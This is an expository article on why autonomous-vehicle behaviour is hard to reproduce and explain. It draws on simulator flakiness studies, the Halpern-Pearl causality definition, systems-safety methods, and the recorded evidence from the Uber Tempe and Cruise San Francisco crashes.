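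This problem affects every simulator with reacting traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their reacting vehicles match real driving. Some researchers therefore replay some or all of the recorded traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) got its most robust results by replaying half of the other road users and letting the rest react. Its explanation is that learned road users can drift or become passive after a few seconds, while replayed ones keep driving assertively. *DriveMLP* (2026) replays all other road users when training its driving software, because the recorded human drive would not be a valid standard for scoring if the surrounding traffic behaved differently.

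An investigator's choice between replayed and reacting traffic depends on how far the simulated car departs from the log. Replayed traffic is the best available option while the car stays close to its recorded path, because it reproduces what real drivers did. Once the car leaves that path, traffic that reacts to it is more believable, but the result then depends on a model of how other drivers behave.

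### Identical inputs, different outcomes

Replaying the same run twice may also give different results. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has been changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati checked two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, for flakiness in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving software, and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran every test ten times. The table shows how often the verdict changed for whichever safety requirement was worst affected.

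| Simulator | Driving software | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot: several neural networks and a conventional controller | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser: one neural network from sensors to controls | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, in a town with traffic | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, alone on a single-lane road | 1% |

The neural networks in Pylot and Transfuser always gave the same output for the same input. Amini and colleagues therefore suspect the simulator, or its timing relative to the driving software, which can make the images differ slightly from one run to the next. They suggest that Pylot's conventional controller corrects some of the resulting errors, while Transfuser has nothing to correct them.

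Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see whether the odd runs were obvious glitches. Only one test showed something physically impossible, the streets disappearing from under the car. In the others, the car became unstable, stopped for no apparent reason or hit a vehicle that it had not hit on another run. Testers therefore can't just discard the runs that look wrong.

Chance and colleagues removed the driving software and sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction in CARLA. They ran six scenarios 1,000 times each and recorded every position ten times a second. When only pedestrians were present, their positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a car's position reached 59 cm. The position of a second car that was not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds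 later.

Collisions and a heavy load on the computer's processors made the variation worse. A busy computer may carry out the simulator's parallel tasks in a different order each time. When Chance and colleagues kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the largest deviation fell to 0.98 cm, just inside their limit. Ignoring what follows a collision is awkward for accident investigators, who may need to explain what happened after the first impact.

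Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

Newer simulation software can still give different results when the same scenario is repeated. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with a newer version of the simulator. In 96 of them, the number of safety violations varied between runs. In one scenario, another vehicle sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused only a minor one. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the first difference between two runs appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that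 most of the variation starts when the simulator sets up the scene. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though with different driving software and no pedestrians.

The standard precautions are to fix the simulator's time step and random seed, and to make it wait for the driving software at every step. These are necessary but not sufficient, since Amini and colleagues had already taken such precautions where the simulators allowed it. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment. To save computing time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96%. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes combining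 several simulators and giving more weight to results they agree on.

An investigator should replay the run several times and report how often the event recurs, because one match cannot show whether a crash happens every time or only in six runs out of ten. Repeats matter even more when the investigator changes something between runs, because ordinary variation could be mistaken for an effect of the change.

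### What a match establishes

Despite these difficulties, replay is a comparatively tractable problem because engineers can measure the error. They can compare the simulated car's position with the real car's position at the same moment, change the model and see whether the gap shrinks. Li and colleagues did this with a neural network that repairs flaws in the rebuilt images. It brought the paths planned by the camera-driven systems 27% to 55% closer to the paths they planned from real images.

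A close match over repeated runs shows that the simulator reproduces this behaviour under these conditions. A developer can then produce the fault on demand and check whether a repair removes it. The match also suggests that the rebuilt scene contains whatever was needed to produce the behaviour.

A match is much weaker evidence about other conditions than about the recorded ones. The two cars with matching stopping distances at 15 m/s would have stopped 6 m apart at 30 m/s. *SensoDat* (2024) reports a real example of drones behaving differently in simulated tests and in the real world.

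A match also does not show which part of the system produced the behaviour. The path, timing and verdict could be the same whether the car in the flooded street failed to detect the water or detected it but misjudged it. Even running the original software does not guarantee that the behaviour has the same cause, because object detectors perform worse on rebuilt images. The simulated car may fail to detect water that the real car detected before driving on.

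In *A Software Tool for Evaluating Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Homaifar, Karimoddini and colleagues (2021) worked with a drone simulator that supplied the true position of every target, along with logs that testers could pause and replay. They still saw a need for a tool to help testers answer "Why did it do that?"

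## Why is it harder to say why a behaviour occurred?

Engineers can check a replay against a recording. They have no comparable record to check an explanation against, because an explanation is partly a claim about something that never happened, for example, that the car would have stopped if the software had detected the water. Several explanations may also fit even a perfect record of a car's movements.

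### One late stop, four causes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 m ahead. The car normally reacts in 0.4 seconds, which on a dry road would let it stop with more than 7 m to spare. This time it starts to brake after 1.2 seconds and hits her at about 28 km/h. The extra 0.8-second delay arose somewhere between the sensors and the brakes, and at least four faults could have caused it.

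| Fault | What a log of the software's internal steps would contain | Change that should make the car brake sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The pedestrian joins the list of detected objects late | Light her better |
| Wrong prediction | She is on the list at once, with a predicted path that stays by the kerb | Give the software her true path |
| Bad trade-off | Her predicted path is right, but the braking rule demands near-certainty of a collision | Lower the threshold for braking |
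| Slow processor | Every result is right, but late | Run the same software on a faster computer |

The car's speed and position are the same at every moment in all four cases, and so is the verdict. A tester without inside access could still change the lighting, but the result might be misleading. Better light might make the car brake earlier even if the real fault was an over-cautious rule, because a clearer image can make the software more certain of a collision. The faults can also combine, so half the delay might come from the detector and half from the processor.

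Investigators faced this problem after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Working from early news reports, Sparrow and colleagues listed four possible explanations. The software might have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position relative to the road. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the hazard but left the response to the human operator because such alarms were so often false.

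The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later obtained the car's internal data from Uber. The table gives the main entries from the NTSB's 2019 accident report.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
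| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, which rules out a missed detection. But whenever the software changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. When it finally placed her in the car's path, a rule delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this rule because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car then began to slow only gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable collision. The explanation therefore involves unstable classification, wrong prediction and a deliberate trade-off, and none of the four early possibilities covers it alone.

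The car slowed from 44.6 mph to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because it was going to turn right at the next intersection. From its speed alone, an outside observer could easily have thought it was reacting to the pedestrian.

### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that the car responded late because the software discarded her earlier positions implies that it would have responded sooner if the software had kept them. Lawyers use this reasoning as the *but-for test*: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two well-known kinds of case in which the test fails.

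Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Removing only one of them would not have saved the forest, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause. The same problem can arise with a car that brakes only when both its camera and its radar report an obstacle. If both miss an obstacle, an engineer who repairs the camera and re-runs the event will find that the car still doesn't brake, and may wrongly conclude that the camera was not at fault.

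In the other case, one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was accurate too, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

Something similar happened in Tempe. The one-second rule prevented hard braking from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, but the car would not have braked hard without that rule either. According to the NTSB, the automated braking could by then no longer avoid the collision, so the ban on hard braking in unavoidable collisions would have applied instead.

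### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause*, the cause of one particular event, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. An investigator first builds a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. For the bottle, the equations are:

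- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

A fact, or a combination of facts, is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the fact, the outcome does not occur.
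3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of it.

Condition 2 is the main part of the definition. Halpern writes it as [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, which means that the outcome φ does not occur when we set the candidate cause X to a different value x′ and hold the variables W at their actual values w. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.

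Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever he does. In Tempe, the ban on hard braking in unavoidable collisions had no effect during the one-second wait. If we hold that fixed and remove the wait, the car brakes hard. The wait is therefore a cause of the car not braking in that second, as common sense suggests.

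In the forest fire example, neither the lightning nor the match is decisive alone, whatever we hold fixed. Halpern's version counts the two together as the cause and each as part of it, whereas the earlier versions count each as a cause. The earlier versions also let an investigator give other variables values they never had, which produced some odd results. For example, if A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun, the 2001 version counts A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the death.

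The answer depends on which variables are in the model. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the model has the same structure as the forest fire. The model can distinguish them only if the investigator adds whose rock hit the bottle. A tester who sees only inputs and outward behaviour often lacks this kind of information.

Causes can also matter to different degrees. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) describes a measure of responsibility equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the cause decisive. Each winning voter has responsibility 1 in a 6–5 election but 1/6 in an 11–0 one, where five others would first have to switch sides. For the car whose camera and radar both missed the obstacle, each sensor has responsibility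 1/2.

Checking whether something meets the definition of a cause can take a lot of computation. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of n variables to hold fixed, or about a million for 20 variables and a quadrillion for 50. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is a cause is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed choice of variables to hold fixed, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If the cause may be a combination of facts, the computer must also show that no smaller combination would do. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that the 2005 version of the definition is even harder to check.

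These results concern the worst case, and a model with five variables is easy to check by hand. The amount of computation becomes a practical problem when each check requires a simulation. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues simulated car crashes on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would have prevented it, excluding the obstacle the car hit. With 19 obstacles, trying the sets in order of size took between 286 and 3,169 simulation runs, depending on the track. Yaacov and colleagues therefore use an approximation, as does *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025).

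Their work also shows that reproducing a failure and preventing it can require different explanations, so a developer who has found a minimal way to trigger a fault may still not know how to stop it. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough on their own to reproduce the collision, but so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore did not prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together did, although those two could not reproduce it by themselves.

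Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, only that it is useful. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) he had already concluded that the equations alone do not settle what counts as a cause. People also rely on a sense of what is normal. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of the person's survival. To avoid this result, an investigator must also judge that it would have been abnormal for this assassin to poison the coffee without the antidote.

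### Late rather than what?

The question also affects the answer. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unstated. He repeats a story in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he was a robber.

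Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to cite a difference between the causal history of P and that of not-Q. If a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay, oxygen was necessary for the fire but doesn't explain why this barn burned and others did not, because all barns contain oxygen.

The Tempe data support different answers to different contrasts:

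- **Why did the car respond late rather than on time?** Its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.
- **Why did it not swerve?** At 1.5 seconds before impact the software had planned to pass her on the right. Then it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked.
- **Why did it slow gently at the end rather than brake hard?** Its designers did not allow hard braking when a collision was unavoidable.

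Changing only the last rule would have made the impact less severe, but the car would still have been slow to recognise the danger. Two investigators can also give different answers without disagreeing, if one is explaining why the car responded late and the other why it braked gently.

The alternative in these questions is hypothetical. Miller distinguishes them from questions that compare two real events, such as why a car slowed for a mannequin in black but not for one with reflective strips. Testers often prefer real comparisons because they have records of both runs. But if the runs differ in several ways at once, comparing them does not isolate a cause.

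### What complex autonomy adds

Autonomous systems have many more variables than a bottle and two rocks, partly because of the state-space explosion. Another reason is that their actions change what they sense next, as in a closed-loop replay. The standard Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't allow such loops. Investigators can remove the loop by giving each quantity a separate variable at each moment, but the model then grows quickly. Five quantities updated ten times a second over the last 5.6 seconds in Tempe would need 280 variables.

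Errors may also appear far from where they began. The software first reclassified the pedestrian four seconds before it recognised an emergency. Some of its labels were understandable, such as "bicycle" for someone pushing one. Changing the label did harm because the prediction software then ignored her earlier positions. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers cannot judge a step's output until they know what the later steps need from it. Sometimes the system behaves badly even though no step makes a mistake. A car may brake badly on ice because its world model contains no data on temperature or recent weather, even if everything in the model is true and the software reasons correctly from it.

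An engineer can at least trace the logic written into conventional software. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) compares a trained network's output to a hunch and warns that diagnosis without access to internal states will be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

The cause may also lie in training. Sparrow and colleagues describe an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers. It may fail to recognise a cougar as a cat even though its code has no bug and its design may be sound. To apply the but-for test, developers would have to add cougars to the training data, retrain the classifier and see whether the mistake disappeared. Rare events make the cause harder to find. Developers often repeat the few examples they have of such events, so the test data look much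 like the training data. Poor results may then not show whether the algorithm or the data caused them.

When a system interacts with people or other machines, its behaviour can have causes that belong to no single component. Haugh and colleagues compare a system's interacting capabilities to a football or basketball team, where it can be very hard to say which player's behaviour led to a defeat. A person and a machine may each choose a workable plan but fail because their plans differ. The question of which one made the mistake may then have no good answer.

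### Is there a root cause?

The NTSB named the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. An attentive operator might have prevented the crash, and so might software that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. The but-for test gives no reason to rank one above the other. Anyone who singles out the operator is judging that a person in her position should normally have been watching. Someone who expects people to lose concentration while supervising a machine might single out the design instead.

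Many safety researchers reject the search for one main cause. Dekker (2017) argues in *The Field Guide* that accidents result from many factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". The Halpern-Pearl definition partly supports him, because it allows an event to have several causes. If a forest fire needs both lightning and a match, each is a cause. But Dekker's formula is too simple for systems with backups. In the last seconds before the Tempe crash, either of two rules was enough to prevent hard braking, so neither was necessary.

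*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, slides from a 2016 course on MIT OpenCourseWare, warns of "root cause seduction", in which finding a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They fix a symptom but not the process behind it, and then have the same accident again. The term "root cause" does not always imply a single cause, however. *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis* (Embrey and Henderson, 2004) describes the method as a search for underlying causes that leads to recommendations for preventing a recurrence. Embrey and Henderson complained, based on a survey of British industry, that few companies looked for these causes systematically.

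The engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) instead treats safety as a problem of control. A car's software controls the brakes, an operator supervises the software, a company manages the operator and a regulator oversees the company. Each sends instructions to the level below and needs feedback from it. An accident happens when this structure fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even when no part has broken.

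*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) examines a system's control structure before an accident happens. As the Department of Defense guidebook describes it, analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to avoid, then draw the control structure. Next, they ask how each control action could become unsafe. A car might fail to brake, brake when it should not, brake too early or too late, or brake for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analysts work out what could lead to each of these, such as missing feedback or an incorrect model of the road.

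The guidebook reports a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, STPA identified 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for handing control safely back to a human might be unsafe. This suggests that STPA finds problems that standard reviews miss, though the case study covers only one aircraft. The guidebook also cautions that results vary with the analysts' expertise and do not include probabilities.

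*Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory* (CAST) applies the same thinking after an accident. For each person or organisation in the structure, investigators ask what its safety responsibilities were, what it did that was unsafe, what it wrongly believed and why its actions made sense at the time. The MIT slides apply CAST to Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, and the crew believed they were on the correct runway. Their airport chart did not match the taxiways, which had changed during construction, and the airline had not passed on a notice the airport had faxed to it. One tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. "Pilot error" describes what happened on the runway, but all these conditions would remain if only that error were corrected.

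In Tempe, Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when it began the one-second wait. The company had also removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

Developers can accept all this and still need to know which part to repair. The MIT slides call blame "the enemy of safety", but that refers to blaming people. When Sparrow and colleagues say developers should be able to allocate blame, they mean locating a fault. Analysing the software and analysing how it was supervised both led to useful changes at Uber. The car's internal data showed that the software was discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions, which a diagram of who supervised whom would not have shown. Uber changed the software to keep those positions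 and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, changes that no study of the prediction software would have suggested.

Engineers can't always simply fix a faulty part once they find it. Sparrow and colleagues separate problems that a better design can solve from trade-offs and from limits that users have to accept. Keeping the pedestrian's earlier positions was a plain improvement, while the one-second wait was a trade-off against false alarms.

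## Can recordings of internal states show where the system went wrong?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's test car had stored its own detections, classifications and predicted paths. Such recordings are an example of the cognitive instrumentation that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends. Haugh and colleagues compare this instrumentation to measuring temperature, pressure, voltage or torque inside a machine. Engineers can use either kind of instrument only during testing, or leave it in place to monitor the system in use.

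### What the instruments record

According to the guidebook, the instruments should log sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its environment, and the steps it took to reach a decision. Engineers then turn the logs into displays that show the internal state and highlight where the system was uncertain or its decisions may be biased. For a car, the display might draw a labeled box around each object the software detected and a line for the object's predicted path. A tester who lays this over a video of the street can quickly spot a pedestrian without a box or a line that points the wrong way.

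Testers can also change something and watch how the internal states respond. The guidebook describes a control panel that lets testers adjust a sensor reading, inject a software fault or override a control algorithm while the instruments are recording.

The recordings should help testers trace a problem to perception, reasoning or decision-making. They should also let testers distinguish coding errors from inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty hardware.

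All this requires specialised engineers and software, makes testing more complicated, and can produce more data than a team can analyse. Sparrow and colleagues add that on military systems, the instruments have to fit within tight limits on space, weight and power. Monitoring also uses computing time. If it slows the software down, it could cause the kind of late braking that testers are trying to explain.

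The guidebook describes cognitive instrumentation as an "emerging solution" for which "resources are lacking," and its only suggested reading is a 2019 paper on explainable AI. Haugh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that work on cognitive instrumentation was beginning, so the official assessment has hardly changed in seven years. Some commercial developers were further ahead. Uber's car, for example, was already recording much of what the guidebook recommends.

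### Narrowing down the fault

Sparrow and colleagues set out several distinctions a tester should be able to make, which can serve as a sequence of checks. Suppose a delivery robot rolls into wet concrete.

The tester first looks for flawed perception, using a recording of what the sensors sent to the perception software and how the world model changed as a result. If the camera image was black, the sensor failed before any software ran. If the image showed wet concrete but the world model listed dry pavement, perception failed. If the world model correctly listed wet concrete but the software predicted that the robot could cross it, the reasoning was at fault. The ground truth for this check is the concrete's actual position and condition.

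This comparison is hard partly because the world model may be in a form that people cannot read, so someone has to translate it first. The designers must also have specified what correct perception would look like for those sensor readings, which depends on the robot's task. The comparison must also account for when each entry was made, because a correct entry is useless if it comes after the wheels have sunk.

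Next, the tester separates poor reasoning from a bad choice. Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. If the robot correctly predicted that it would get stuck and drove on to save four minutes, it made a bad choice. The tester can check a prediction against what happened next, but can judge a choice only against priorities the designers have stated, for example that the robot must never risk getting stuck to save time.

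A world model can also be incorrect, meaning that it contradicts the ground truth, or incomplete, meaning that it lacks something the system needs, like that of the car braking on ice without temperature data. If the robot's world model correctly describes the concrete as flat, grey and free of obstacles but has no entry for firmness, a comparison with the ground truth finds no error. A model can also hold the right kind of information in too little detail. Sparrow and colleagues note that knowing it has rained within the last week is less useful than knowing it has been raining for half an hour. To identify such gaps, testers may have to add the missing information and see whether the system's decisions improve. It is best to do this early, because the remedy may be an extra sensor.

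Finally, if a trained component made the mistake, the tester asks whether the algorithm or the training data was at fault. The ground truth here is whether the labels match the pictures and whether the pictures cover the conditions in which the robot will work. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. A log of such a system's outputs could look perfect if the test pictures had the same bias. Engineers can test the system on examples held back from training, or try other algorithms on the same data. If several algorithms make the same mistake, the data are the more likely cause.

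When people and machines work together, the fault may also lie with the person or in how the two interact. Sparrow and colleagues describe an operator who overlooks a threat that a radar system was supposed to point out. The radar may have missed the threat, the software may have misclassified it or judged that no alert was needed, or the system may have chosen a poor way to alert the operator. Or the alert may have worked and the operator failed to notice it. To find out which happened, testers need to record the person as well as the machine.

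### What the Tempe recordings settled

The driving system in Uber's test car stored sensor data and decisions, a tablet logged the operator's taps, and a camera filmed her. Volvo, which built the car, had also fitted control modules that kept 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) says that Volvo's and Uber's data on the car's motion were consistent.

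Investigators relied on Uber to learn what the software had perceived. The company gave them a summary and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director as two of the three members of the group that examined the automation.

The recordings make it possible to check the four explanations that Sparrow and colleagues had drawn from press reports.

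| Possible explanation in 2018 | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| Perception: the software mistook the pedestrian for something harmless | Partly right. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it treated her as stationary whenever it classified her as an unknown object |
| Perception: it misjudged her position relative to the road | No sign of this. The reported errors concern her classification and predicted path |
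| Reasoning: it predicted that she would be out of the way in time | Wrong in detail. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane |
| Choice: it recognised the hazard but left the response to the operator because of false alarms | Largely right, but only for the last 1.2 seconds |

Whenever the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, it predicted her movement based on her new class. It gave most classes a likely goal; for example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

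The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed speed and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A single correct classification in Tempe would therefore not have been enough to predict the crossing.

In Sparrow and colleagues' terms, the world model was both incorrect and incomplete. It contained the wrong class for the pedestrian, and it lacked the pedestrian's earlier positions and any expectation that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber had good reason to include that expectation, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met jaywalking pedestrians, and it trained operators to watch for them.

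The recordings do not show whether an algorithm or its training data was at fault. The NTSB blames the system's failure to recognise a pedestrian on a design that did not account for jaywalking. But the timeline does not show why the system kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

The NTSB also gives the limits that caused the weak braking. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency, so even without the one-second wait, the car would have hit the pedestrian before its braking reached the 7 m/s² limit. Uber later raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time needed to 0.35 seconds.

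The software planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell, even from this detailed log, whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no alerts or taps from that time. The camera filmed her looking down for five of the last six seconds. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

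Uber could have used the same camera to prevent the crash. In the year before the crash, it had reviewed footage and identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage.

Uber's system switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever it was driving, a contributing decision that would be easy to miss in a log of the driving software. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. The Volvo recorder therefore had no data on how Volvo's braking system would have responded.

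Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Investigators had to know how the car was configured, as well as what its software had recorded, to discover that a missing safeguard mattered.

Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018. This version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It contained several changes, so the result suggests that the repair worked but does not show which change was responsible.

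### A robotaxi that lost track of a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first car hit her. The robotaxi then slowed only marginally and struck her at 18.6 mph. Smart Cities Dive reports that it then moved to a side lane at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

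Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three software errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and incorrectly identified the car's own location. As a result, the car kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

All three are errors of fact, which investigators can identify by comparing the world model with the ground truth. Based on Exponent's findings, the false information the car acted on was a larger problem than its rule for what to do after a collision, since moving out of traffic can be sensible after a minor one. A tester who saw only the car's movements might have blamed the rule.

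*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes some of these errors as forgetting. The software lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her. When the robotaxi began to move again, its software no longer took into account that the vehicle had just run over what was presumably a person. Her legs were partly visible to one of the robotaxi's cameras, but the software did not detect them.

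In Tempe, too, the software discarded information it had held moments earlier. Investigators have to compare successive snapshots of the world model to find such an error, because a single snapshot does not show that anything has disappeared.

Even with detailed records, analyses differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Fox Business reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the impact, but that its programming could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit.

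Both views could be right, since software that cannot predict a collision might still slow down when someone is standing in traffic nearby. The disagreement is partly about how cautious a robotaxi should be, which recordings of its internal states cannot settle. A more cautious operating policy, such as having the car wait for a remote operator's approval before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, could also have prevented the dragging without any improvement in perception.

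Regulators also have to receive recordings before they can use them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise later published Exponent's analysis with some passages blacked out.

### Test equipment that looks inside

In both crashes, investigators depended on what the developer had chosen to record. Some test engineers have tried to build equipment that routinely collects internal data.

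*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes TACE, a system from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for testing autonomous drones in flight. One on-board component feeds the drone simulated sensor data, so that it responds to aircraft and vehicles that are not there. Another, called the Watchdog, checks whether the drone is about to break a safety limit, such as a no-go area or a minimum distance from other vehicles, and takes control if necessary. In flight tests in Maryland, the Watchdog kept the drone from taking actions that testers had defined as unsafe.

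By 2015, TACE could already compare what a drone did with what it should have done and return a pass or fail. The component for explaining the drone's actions was still under development, and Scheidt and colleagues called this "a significant challenge". They planned to add a white-box monitor that would let testers follow the reasons for a drone's decisions during a flight. *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems* (Scheidt, 2016) includes a diagram of TACE with a black-box monitor and a white-box monitor side by side. The diagram shows the intended design, but not how well the white-box monitor could explain a decision.

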